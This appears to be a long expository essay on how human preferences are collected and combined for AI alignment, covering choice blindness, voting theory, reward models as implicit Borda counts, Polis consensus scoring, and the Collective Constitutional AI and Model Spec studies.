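Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the test with the comparisons used to train language models. Fifty people each chose the better of two AI responses in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that presented it as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants did not object to 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected response, which described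 Lucifer as a planet.

The figure probably underestimates how much people remembered. The page showed neither the other response nor a label, and participants who criticised the response counted as noticing only if they said it was the wrong one. Forty per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The experiment also altered what people saw after they had chosen, which doesn't happen in ordinary rating, so it casts more doubt on written reasons than on the choices.

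Wu separately tested how much wrong choices matter by reversing some of the preferences in a public dataset and training reward models on it. Reversing 10 per cent at random lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, as expected if random slips mostly cancel out. Reversing the 30 per cent of pairs that were the closest calls did far more damage than reversing the clearest 30 per cent. This is worrying because people waver most on close calls, although wavering is milder than reversing every close call, since it leaves many of those answers unchanged.

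Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in existing ratings. In PRISM, one participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers took this as a sign that the participant had no real preference about a greeting. However, PRISM participants usually rated a response alongside others, so a low score could also mean that the alternatives were better. The researchers then selected 44 repeated ratings of identical responses whose scores differed by at least 15 points, and judged that 25 reflected no preference at all. Because they selected only inconsistent ratings, this result doesn't show how common ratings without a preference are.

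They also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. On pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7 per cent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. There were only three such pairs, so the percentage could be quite different for other requests.

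One response to inconsistency is to drop the least consistent raters. In PluriHarms, this changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests, because those raters had judged requests less harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be arithmetic, since someone who gives almost everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, dropping inconsistent raters would favour severe raters as well as reliable ones. In the larger kidney study, the people whose answers were least stable also took more features into account, so excluding them might remove those who were weighing the most considerations.

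### Imagined choices and flattering answers

People's answers can also be consistent and still not match what they would do. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do in an imagined situation and what they do in a real one. A man may say that he would want the full truth about his illness, then find in the consulting room that he would rather not hear it. Participants in the kidney studies never had to face the patients they turned down. Hall and colleagues note that economists have often dismissed stated preferences entirely and relied on market decisions instead. But real stakes don't remove every distortion. Tversky and Kahneman found that framing reversed choices about real money as well as imagined sums.

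Some people give the answer that makes them look good. To avoid sounding harsh, a respondent may say that a criminal record should not count against a kidney patient. If she gives the same answer a week later, her test-retest agreement is perfect, so repeating the question won't reveal the problem.

Anonymous forms reduce the pressure, and an old survey technique reduces it further. Each person tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 65 per cent say yes, about 50 points come from people who tossed heads. The other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true answer is yes for about 30 per cent of people. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is truthful, which protects respondents but makes the answers unsuitable for modelling individuals.

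### How well the remedies work

Repeating questions is the only remedy that both measures and reduces slips, but it is expensive, and few people in the larger kidney study finished. Of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, only 132 completed all five sessions. Developers could instead repeat a small sample of questions, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, to find which subjects people waver on, then spend money on further questions about those.

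Asking a question in several wordings reveals framing effects that repeating one wording would miss. It doesn't show which wording is right, and averaging the answers to the two versions of the disease question would give a nearly even split, which neither group gave. A developer can show the same person both versions, point out that they are equivalent, and ask her to settle on one answer. The philosophers' results are discouraging, but the philosophers only had to imagine other wordings, which is harder to do well than comparing two versions on a page.

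Asking people for their reasons works better for finding out what an answer means than for checking whether it is sincere. Choice blindness studies show that people can justify an answer they never gave. But the kidney interviews revealed thresholds and missing facts that choices alone would not have shown. Reasons can also reveal that raters mean different things by the same word, as PRISM participants did by "truthfulness". Repeating the questions can't reveal this, because each rater may answer consistently.

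There is little evidence that extra time alone helps. In the second kidney study, answers that took at least nine seconds were 92.1 per cent stable, compared with 93.1 per cent overall. People probably take longer over hard choices, so the lower figure doesn't show that thinking longer makes answers less stable. Fifteen seconds is also a weak test of deliberation, and new facts or a conversation may help in ways that a delay can't.

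Recording uncertainty takes little effort and avoids turning a guess into a preference. Research cited by Ghafouri and colleagues found that surveys that offer "I don't know" get very different results from those that don't. However, some people will use the option to avoid a hard choice even when they lean one way. People's reports of their own certainty are also an imperfect guide, as the philosophers with "stable" opinions showed. It is safer to combine people's stated confidence with how often they repeat an answer. If a woman favours disclosure six times out of ten and says she isn't sure, a developer should record a 60 per cent leaning instead of a yes.

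## Combining answers that disagree

Suppose a hundred people with settled views rank three policies for how a medical assistant should handle a poor prognosis. Under A, the assistant volunteers the prognosis. Under B, it asks how much the patient wants to know. Under C, it says nothing unless the patient raises the subject. Fifty-one people rank them A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A.

### Two fair rules with different winners

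The majority method compares the policies in pairs. A beats B by 51 to 49 and beats C by the same margin, so A wins. The Borda count gives 2 points to each person's first choice, 1 to the second and 0 to the last.

| Policy | Points from the 51 | Points from the 49 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | 0 | 102 |
| B | 51 | 98 | 149 |
| C | 0 | 49 | 49 |

B wins comfortably. Both rules treat all hundred people alike, but majority comparison gives the larger group its favourite, while the Borda count favours a policy that everyone ranks fairly high. A designer who uses the Borda count here is making a value judgement, which the rankings can't settle, that sparing 49 people their last choice matters more than giving 51 people their first. The hundred could vote on which rule to use, but someone would have to choose a rule for that vote too.

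B also wins the Borda count only because C is on the form, even though everyone thinks C is worse than B. Without C, A would have won by 51 points to 49. Someone who drafts the options can therefore help a favourite by adding an inferior version of it.

Majority comparison doesn't have this fault, but it can fail to produce a winner. Suppose 34 people rank three policies A, B, C, another 33 rank them B, C, A, and the last 33 C, A, B. Then A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 67 to 33, and C beats A by 66 to 34. Whichever policy the designer picks, about two-thirds of people would prefer one particular alternative.

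### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer rule avoids every such problem. His theorem covers rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking without cycles. He set four conditions:

- The rule works for any rankings people might submit (unrestricted domain).
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y (the Pareto condition).
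- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single person's preferences always prevail (non-dictatorship).

No rule meets all four conditions. Few designers would want to give up the Pareto condition or let one person decide everything, so in practice they relax one of the other two. The Borda count violates independence, which is why removing C changed the winner.

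A designer can also give up the first condition if people's views follow a simple pattern. Suppose the policies lie on a line from most to least disclosure, and everyone likes a policy less the further it is from their favourite. Then majority cycles can't occur (ties aside), and the middle person's favourite wins. In the cycle above, the people who rank the policies C, A, B break this pattern because they like silence best but prefer full disclosure to asking. Views on a single question may often fit the pattern, but views on everything an assistant does are unlikely to fit on one line.

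Another option is to stop asking for a complete ranking. A hospital that needs only one policy could pick a winner, or draw lots when there is a cycle. This is harder for developers who train a reward model, because the model gives every response a number, and numbers always form a ranking. A reward model trained on the cycle above would score all three policies almost equally, so it would predict that people split about evenly on every pair, when they actually split two to one.

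### A mild majority against a strong minority

Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings, which don't show how much anyone cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a company whose assistant helps American students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families. Most customers are well off and would rather see something else, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less often. Most customers then get slightly more useful answers, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

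If 80 students each gain 1 unit of benefit from dropping the subject and 20 each lose 10, the total gain is 80 and the total loss is 200. Majority voting would still drop the subject, as would the Borda count, which is the same as majority voting when there are only two options. Adding up the gains and losses would keep it.

Adding up people's utilities requires numbers that mean the same thing for everybody. Rating scales don't supply them, since one person's 8 may not equal another's. Deriving the numbers from choices between gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, doesn't solve the problem. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten gives her ten times the weight in the total but leaves every choice she would make unchanged, so her behaviour can't show which version is right.

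A common remedy is to rescale each person's ratings so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. This stops people from gaining influence by using extreme numbers, but it assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone. With two options, each student's favourite scores 1 and the other 0, so adding the rescaled ratings is the same as counting votes, and the grant loses by 80 to 20.

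People do often compare how strongly different people feel about things. Almost everyone would agree that missing college is worse than reading an irrelevant paragraph. A designer can make the same comparison using facts about income and consequences instead of ratings, but the designer is then choosing the weights and should disclose that.

### Letting models of voters decide

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses Moral Machine data to build such a voting system for a machine. The data contain 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people. The paper describes each outcome of a crash by 23 features, such as whether the victims are crossing legally.

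For each voter, they estimated a weight for every feature of an outcome. The outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features. The probability that a voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is Φ(β · (x − z)), where β is the voter's list of weights and Φ converts a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent and a difference of 1 gives 84 per cent. They then averaged the 1.3 million lists into one in advance, because a car with failed brakes wouldn't have time to run a million models. A car facing a dilemma would use the average weights to score each outcome and choose the one with the highest score.

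Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule makes little difference after this step. The outcome with the highest average score wins, or ties for first place, under the Borda count, majority comparison and many other common rules. But the theorem applies to the averaged model, which treats disagreement as random variation around one shared set of scores. No such model can reproduce the rankings of the 51 people and the 49, which give different winners under different rules, so the decision to average matters more than the later choice of rule.

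Averaging assumes that one voter's weights are comparable with another's. Suppose three voters' weights for sparing the young are +3, −1 and −1. The average is +0.33, so the car favours the young although two of the three voters would not. The first voter may care more about age, or may only have answered more consistently. The model treats everybody's choices as equally random, so it gives larger weights to people who answer more consistently. It also adds features up, so it cannot represent rules with thresholds, such as those people described in the kidney interviews.

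Each voter had made only about 14 choices, which is very few for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with 10 features and 20 voters, models learned from 30 choices per voter picked the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time, and 100 choices per voter raised this to 92.4 per cent. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across voters. They also quote Vincent Conitzer and others, who argued in an earlier paper that combining people's views may cancel out individual moral mistakes. That is plausible for mistakes particular to one person, but not for a prejudice that most voters share.

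On the Moral Machine data, the averaged model agreed with a Borda count over the individual models in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1 per cent of those with ten. Averaging therefore rarely produced a choice that a majority of the modelled voters opposed. This test doesn't measure how well the models represent the actual voters. A related project for a Pittsburgh food charity had a few dozen voters who knew the work, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. Its models predicted their choices about 90 per cent of the time, which suggests that a small, well-informed group can be easier to represent than a million casual participants.

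*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues against using the Moral Machine as a benchmark, because measuring how closely an algorithm matches the combined answers treats survey data as a proxy for moral facts. Noothigattu and colleagues intended their system for cases where no agreed moral principles exist and the law doesn't settle the matter. That restriction weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it, since people may agree on something wrong.

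### What averaging gives a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, calculated how often the minority's choice wins when designers average weights. They assumed two groups, with everyone in agreement within each group, and looked only at cases where the groups disagree. They represented each group's weights as an arrow of length 1, and the averaged arrow points somewhere between the two.

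A minority of 30 per cent wins a smaller share of disputes the more it disagrees with the majority. If the two groups disagree on half of all possible choices, their arrows are at right angles and the average lies 23 degrees from the majority's arrow. The minority then wins 23/90, or about 26 per cent, of the disputes. If the groups disagree on five choices in six, the angle between their arrows is 150 degrees and the minority wins only about an eighth of the disputes.

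Feffer and colleagues present averaging as unfair to the minority, since 30 per cent of the people get less than 30 per cent of the decisions. But averaging is more generous than a separate majority vote on each dilemma, which would give this minority nothing. A lottery that picks one person at random and follows her preferences would give it exactly 30 per cent. Economists have called this method unattractive because it ignores everyone else and leaves so much to chance.

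### The voting rule inside a reward model

Training a reward model on many raters' comparisons works like an election, even if developers don't think of it as one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for cases where something that affects the raters' choices, such as who they are, is missing from the training data. With enough data, unrestricted scores and every pair shown equally often, the model ranks responses by how often they win across all their comparisons, which is the same order that the Borda count gives.

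If the hundred people compared the three policies as pairs of responses, A would win 51 per cent of its comparisons. B would win 49 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, for an average of 74.5 per cent, and C would average 24.5 per cent. Multiplying these shares by 200 gives the Borda totals of 102, 149 and 49. The reward model would therefore score B highest, although a majority prefers A, and a language model trained to maximise the reward would follow B. That may be a good result, but the developers would have used the Borda count without deciding to.

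The result also depends on which pairs the raters see. If nearly all raters compared A with B, A would rank first. The team that selects responses for comparison therefore has some influence over the result, much like a person who drafts a ballot.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each response instead of one number. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that something unrecorded, such as income, is dividing the raters. When they tested the method on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, it detected the conflict between the two. Avoiding responses that might score very badly also made the reward model less likely to favour responses to prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. For the Pell Grant, a wide range would reveal the disagreement but wouldn't show which side has more at stake.

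*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), by Luise Ge and colleagues, tests reward models against two conditions from voting theory, the Pareto condition and pairwise majority consistency. The second requires a model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. In the 51–49 example, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, but the Borda order is B, A, C, so it fails this condition.

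Ge and colleagues study linear reward models, which score a response by adding up weighted features. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), the model that fits the data best can violate both conditions. It can fail the Pareto condition, ranking Y above X when everyone prefers X, because a linear model can't adjust one response's score by itself. Changing the weight on a feature changes the score of every response that has it, so the best overall fit may get a unanimous pair wrong. Ge and colleagues adapted a voting rule that avoids this. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that reduces, but doesn't eliminate, violations of the two conditions compared with the usual linear method.

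### How far training can fall short of average welfare

A developer might care less about voting conditions than about how well users are served on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how far a training method can fall short of this goal. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had.

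They scale each user's utilities from 0 to 1 and assume that people choose between responses with some randomness. The higher a number β is, the more reliably people choose the response they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3 per cent of the time, but someone who values them at 0.1 and 0 picks the first 62 per cent of the time.

An example based on their proof shows why comparisons can't always reveal which response has the highest average utility. Suppose a fifth of users value response A at 1 and all other responses at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and all the others at 0.1. In a comparison with any other response, the first group chooses A 99.3 per cent of the time and the second chooses it 38 per cent of the time, so overall A wins almost exactly half. The other responses also split evenly among themselves. No method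 can identify A as the best response from these results, even though its average utility is 0.2 and every other response's is 0.08.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), however many users there are. At β = 5 this limit is about 2.5, so the best possible guarantee is about 40 per cent of the achievable average.

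Training with a reward model has a weaker guarantee. If there is no limit on how far training can move the model, the distortion at β = 5 is at most about 6.4. In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the original, and the worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with β. Suppose raters mostly compare A and B with a popular response C, which the original model almost never produces. A few people love B, and most people slightly prefer A to B. B may beat C slightly more often than A does, and so get a higher score than A, even though A is much better on average. Training then favors B, because the trained model has to stay too close to the original to produce C often.

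An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback does achieve the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture would beat in direct comparisons, instead of scoring responses. In a majority cycle, it would choose among the policies at random. If the 51 and the 49 always answered according to their rankings, it would choose A. But if the 51 only slightly preferred A, they would often pick B by chance, and B would win. The wavering that makes individual answers unreliable is useful here because it shows that a preference is weak. This works only if people waver because they care little, and someone torn between two serious harms may waver just as much.

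These are contrived worst cases, so they don't measure how badly existing assistants serve people. The question is also disputed. The bibliography of *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists another 2026 paper whose title describes this kind of training as "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

### Testing a whole system by voting conditions

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), by Conitzer and colleagues, argues for using voting theory when raters disagree. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues extend the argument from training to the whole life of a system. They identify collective decisions about whether to build the system, what data to use, who labels the data, and when the system is ready for release.

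They also treat the finished system as a voting rule. It takes a user's request and the stated preferences of everyone with a stake in the answer, and produces an output. Testers can then check it against familiar conditions for voting rules, though some need care. Anonymity, which requires the rule to treat everyone alike, holds trivially if the system ignores everyone. Participation requires that stating a preference never leaves a person worse off. A system could fail this condition if it used people's stated preferences for some purpose of its own.

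No one can prove that a large AI system always meets such conditions, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting how often it breaks them. One practical test compares the system's output with and without the public's preferences as input. If people prefer the output produced without their input, the consultation has made things worse. The proposal is still theoretical, and testers would need a reliable way to find out which outputs people prefer. That raises the earlier difficulties of asking them.

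### Polis and agreement across groups

Polis, a program for large online discussions, uses a rule meant to stop the largest group from dominating. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements. The program sorts participants into opinion groups by how similarly they vote. It then calculates each statement's "group-aware consensus" by multiplying the fraction of each group that agrees with it. Anthropic has used Polis to draft a public constitution for a language model.

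Suppose 95 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another support the statement "The assistant should always volunteer a prognosis". Its score is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. "The assistant should ask first" has 60 per cent support in each group, so it scores 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 and ranks higher. If the groups are the same size, the first statement has slightly more supporters overall, 62.5 per cent against 60. If the first group has 900 members and the second 100, the first statement's overall support rises to 88.5 per cent, but it still ranks lower because the formula ignores group size.

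The rule favours statements that every group can tolerate, which is a reasonable aim for an assistant that has to serve all of them. Like the Habermas Machine, it can also favour a vague statement everybody accepts over one precise enough to guide a drafter.

The rule gives a low score to any demand that one group makes and another resists. This protects a minority from the majority's demands, but it also blocks the minority's own. If 95 per cent of disabled patients want a costly change and only 30 per cent of other people do, the change scores 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, however badly those patients need it. When groups disagree, the rule tends to leave things as they are. A minority too small or scattered for the program to recognise as a group gets no separate protection.

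### Strategic answers and organised groups

The examples so far assume that everyone answers honestly, but most rules sometimes reward people who don't. Under the Borda count, the 51 who want A can pretend to rank the policies A, C, B. A still gets 102 points, C rises to 100 and B falls to 98, so A wins. If the 49 expect this, they can pretend to rank the policies C, B, A. C then gets 149 points and wins, although it is nobody's real first choice and the 51 like it least.

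Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward models have the same weakness because they follow the Borda order. A rater who wants A to win could mark C better than B whenever she sees that pair. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any rule that doesn't use chance will sometimes reward a false ranking if at least three options can win and no one person dictates the result.

Averaging is especially easy to exploit. In the model studied by Feffer and colleagues, the majority can always exaggerate its differences from the minority just enough to bring the average back to its own true view. Whenever the two groups' answers settle, the majority gets its way on every point of disagreement. If the groups are nearly equal in size and almost completely opposed, the answers never settle, because each group keeps having a reason to change its own.

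Some rules give people no reason to exaggerate. When people vote on a single number, such as the highest error rate they would accept in a diagnosis, the median works well because someone whose limit is already above it gains nothing by naming a higher one. Bachmann and colleagues recommend medians for this kind of threshold. Taking the median of each weight separately wouldn't help Feffer's minority, though, because the median would always be the majority's weight. The lottery that follows one random person also gives people no reason to lie, since the preference they state might decide everything.

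How much this matters depends on the setting. A paid rater who sees a few dozen anonymous responses has little motive to answer strategically and little influence. Campaigners have more of both in an open consultation that a company has promised to follow. Suppose 1,000 people in two groups have voted on a statement, with 95 per cent of each group agreeing, for a group-aware score of about 0.90. If 100 campaigners then join and form a third group in which only 10 per cent agree, overall support falls to 87 per cent, but the score falls to 0.09. Giving each group a near-veto therefore gives campaigners a reason to form their own group.

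Developers can mostly prevent organised groups from skewing a vote by inviting a random sample instead of letting anyone take part. But some of these groups have good reason to campaign. Patients' associations do so because their members are ill, and a random sample of a thousand adults might include only one or two people with their disease. To be fair to such groups, developers could consult them at length when deciding what to ask, then let only the sample vote.

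### Several specifications instead of one

Some disagreements don't need a common answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which half of users value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other half value them the opposite way. Any single policy, even a random mixture, gives users an average value of 0.5. An assistant that knows which kind of user it is talking to can give everyone the response they prefer, which raises the average to 1.

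Brodkey and colleagues train one model that responds differently to different groups, using one comparison from each user. Groups overlap, since a user may be old, religious and a nurse, and training a separate model for every combination of 20 such characteristics could require over a million models. Their method avoids this by combining what it has learned about each group a user belongs to. If there is enough data on each group, it guarantees every group a result close to what Nash learning guarantees the whole population.

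One test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees. For the group that Nash learning served worst, the best single choice would have been 28 per cent better on average than what the group received. With the new method, the gap for the worst-served group was 8 per cent. The gains depend on knowing something relevant about users. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the method's worst-case guarantee is no better than that of a single policy.

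Coffee is an easy case because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else. The medical assistant could also let each patient choose how much to hear, which would satisfy most of the 51 and most of the 49. It couldn't do this for an unconscious patient whose children disagree about what he would want to be told. Separate settings also can't resolve a dispute about whether an assistant should help people make weapons, because the people at risk don't choose the setting.

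Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale discuss a proposal called "personalisation within bounds", which lets users adjust a model as long as they don't break the community's rules. This greatly reduces the number of questions that need a collective answer, but those that remain tend to be the most bitterly disputed. Developers must also decide how an assistant learns which settings a person wants. If it guesses from age and religion, a devout woman who wants blunt medical facts may get a gentler version and never learn that the blunt one was available.

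## Turning combined answers into a specification

Suppose a hospital has used a voting rule to combine the public's answers about four situations its AI medical assistant might face. It still has to decide what the assistant should do in a fifth situation.

| Situation | Public verdict | Rule 1: tell patients who ask | Rule 2: tell patients who ask or have a decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
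| Asks for her prognosis | Tell | Tell | Tell |
| Asks while deciding on an operation | Tell | Tell | Tell |
| Hasn't asked, nothing to decide | Don't tell | Don't tell | Don't tell |
| Has said she doesn't want to know, nothing to decide | Don't tell | Don't tell | Don't tell |
| Hasn't asked, about to agree to a painful operation | None | Don't tell | Tell |

Both rules fit every verdict, so putting the same four situations to another million people wouldn't help the hospital choose between them. It could ask about the fifth, but there would always be other situations the public hadn't judged. Ten yes-or-no details make 1,024 possible situations. If the public has judged 100 of them, 924 remain, and 2^924 different rules agree with those verdicts. Most of these rules are absurd, such as one that makes an exception for a single blood type. A drafter rejects them at once because she has some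 idea of the reasons behind the verdicts. But the verdicts don't include the reasons she needs to choose between the two sensible rules.

Caputo (2026) points out in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that judges face much the same problem. A judge starts with the written rules, looks for a pattern in earlier cases and extends it to the new one. If several patterns fit equally well, she chooses between them on grounds like justice or policy. Caputo quotes the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought that anyone trying to regulate the future suffers from "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". A drafter doesn't know which situations will arise, and the public may not yet have a view about them. The comparison with judges is less reassuring than it sounds, though, because a judge gives her reasons in public, where later judges can use them, while an assistant settles most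 of its hard cases in private conversations.

### What each form loses

A reward model settles the fifth situation automatically, because it gives every possible response a score. But nobody can look up why one response scored higher than another, so a patient who objects has no written rule to challenge. One of OpenAI's main arguments for a public, written Model Spec is that it lets people tell whether a behaviour they dislike is a mistake or a policy.

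Written rules don't record how many people supported them, so "Ask before volunteering a prognosis" reads the same whether 51 or 95 per cent of people wanted it. They also depend on words whose meaning nobody voted on. OpenAI calls "Be honest" a good value but not a complete decision procedure. Its Model Spec therefore specifies that when honesty conflicts with warmth, the assistant should be polite but shouldn't tell white lies that amount to flattery and harm the user's interests. A survey in which people rated honesty and kindness separately couldn't have supplied that rule.

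A collection of judged cases keeps the details that rules leave out, and the assistant handles a new patient by finding the most similar earlier ones. But the woman about to agree to a painful operation resembles one earlier patient because both face a decision, and another because neither has asked. A person or a model must decide which similarity matters, and that means choosing between the two rules again. Criteria written for a single prompt, like those in CoVal, keep more of people's reasons, but they too apply only to that prompt until someone generalises them.

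Developers therefore combine these forms. OpenAI's Model Spec has hard rules that no user can override, defaults that users can change, lists of considerations for grey areas, and short examples. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved response provides the plan, while the other requires the user to justify the business ethically first. OpenAI uses few examples and tries to choose cases near a difficult boundary, because these give the most guidance on similar cases.

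In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Claude's constitution, says he thinks such documents matter more for creating and grading training data than as instructions the model reads during a conversation. The grader must interpret the text thousands of times, so it fills many of the gaps that the drafters left.

### A constitution from public votes

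In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried to carry out the whole process, from gathering public opinion to training a model. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the method in detail in *Collective Constitutional AI*. An earlier Anthropic post about the experiment, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, lists the team's judgement calls, including some the team regretted.

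They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have read about generative AI recently or discussed it with friends or family. In a pilot without this condition, people were confused and submitted statements that made no sense. The condition is understandable, but it excluded people who had never thought about AI and would still have to live with it.

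Participants used Polis to vote on rules for a chatbot and could add their own after casting 30 votes. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by the constitution that Anthropic's employees had written. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275 statements. It dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. But the statement also expressed a view about whether an assistant should protect its users' secrets or the public, which a drafter could have kept while dropping the impossible instruction.

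To decide which of the 275 statements to include, the researchers ranked them by group-aware consensus, the Polis score that multiplies together the support in each of the two opinion groups. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and went down the ranking until they had the same number from the public. The lowest score to make the list was 0.723. They matched the number of ideas to keep the two documents comparable and reduce the risk that training would fail, and they acknowledge that no threshold was uniquely right.

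A statement at that threshold had about 85 per cent support in each group, if both groups liked it equally. The votes measure that support only roughly. Even if every vote had gone to one of the 275 surviving statements, they would have averaged 139 votes each, or about 70 from each group if the groups were the same size. With 70 votes, support of 85 per cent could easily be off by 8 points, so chance probably decided whether some statements near the threshold met it.

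### Editing the public's words

In Constitutional AI, the training method, a model uses written principles to choose between two responses. Participants had written sentences such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", which the researchers merged with "AI should not encourage racism" and "AI should not discriminate on race or sexual preference". Under the principle Anthropic published, the model should prefer the response that does least to express or encourage racism and sexism, or to treat people differently by race or sexuality. This is close to the original meaning, but nobody voted on the merged sentence.

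Merging also changes how much weight an idea gets. If forty participants submit versions of one demand and a single participant submits another, each demand may end up as one principle. Anthropic's team worried that keeping duplicates would give some ideas extra weight arbitrarily, because the software didn't show everyone the same statements. They also recognised that keeping them might have reflected majority opinion better, and were unsure whether they had made the right choice. They could have avoided much of the rewriting by putting each participant's exact words into a fixed template for choosing the most consistent response, but they kept their usual style because they knew it worked in training.

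About half the ideas in the public's finished document also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's document put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

The constitution left out most of what divided the two groups. One statement was that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups to be included. Leaving them out is a defensible way to treat a disagreement, but a model still has to respond when a user asks about compulsory vaccination. Without guidance from the constitution, its response will probably depend on its earlier training.

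### What the public's model did differently

Anthropic trained two small models in the same way, one using the public constitution and the other using the company's. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The public model was less biased on all nine characteristics in a test of social stereotypes. The difference was especially large for disability and physical appearance, which may be partly due to the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility. When asked about contentious subjects, the public model tended to reframe them positively where the other refused.

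On a test that compares models' answers to opinion poll questions with those of different groups, both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. The public constitution didn't change this, as one would expect given that it omits the main political disagreements.

The experiment showed that developers can train a working model on principles from the public. It is much weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of whether it followed its constitution. Anthropic described the difference in bias between the two models as small but clear, and as the only clear difference its tests found. Anthropic also trained both models on the same prompts, which it later thought was probably a mistake, because few of those prompts may have been relevant to some of the public's principles.

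An early version of the models replied to "hey" by apologising for its inappropriate and harmful previous responses. The engineers traced this to the large share of training data about avoiding harm and fixed it by giving that data less weight. The weight mattered much more than they had expected. The public had voted on what the model should value but had no say in this weight, and few participants could have formed an opinion about it. Anyone who wants public control over a model's behaviour has to consider training choices like this one as well as the document.

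### Comparing rankings with the Model Spec

In its August 2025 study, OpenAI examined where the public disagreed with an existing document, the Model Spec. The roughly one thousand participants, whose rankings and criteria also produced CoVal, never read the Spec. They ranked four responses to each prompt, and a model that OpenAI calls the Model Spec Ranker ranked the same four by applying the Spec.

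When the Ranker used GPT-5 Thinking, then a new OpenAI model, participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of speech in areas such as political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent agreement can't all count as approval of the document. GPT-5 Thinking was trained on human preference data before it was given the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how it interpreted the text. The model might have agreed with participants fairly often without the Spec. Running it without the document, or with a version that reverses some of its rules, would show how much of the agreement came from the text. The Spec also leaves room for interpretation. OpenAI's example is a rule that the model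 should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which readers could apply in quite different ways.

OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in participants' rankings and explanations and suggested new wording. The Ranker applied the new wording, and OpenAI kept proposals that brought the Ranker's rankings closer to participants'. Giving the model large batches of conversations produced many of the same proposals as giving it one conversation at a time.

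In the other version, a researcher read the responses as a whole and drafted the changes. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or didn't address it. This worked better on at least one sensitive subject, because in one conversation the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. This version would not scale to a million people, because no researcher could read all their explanations.

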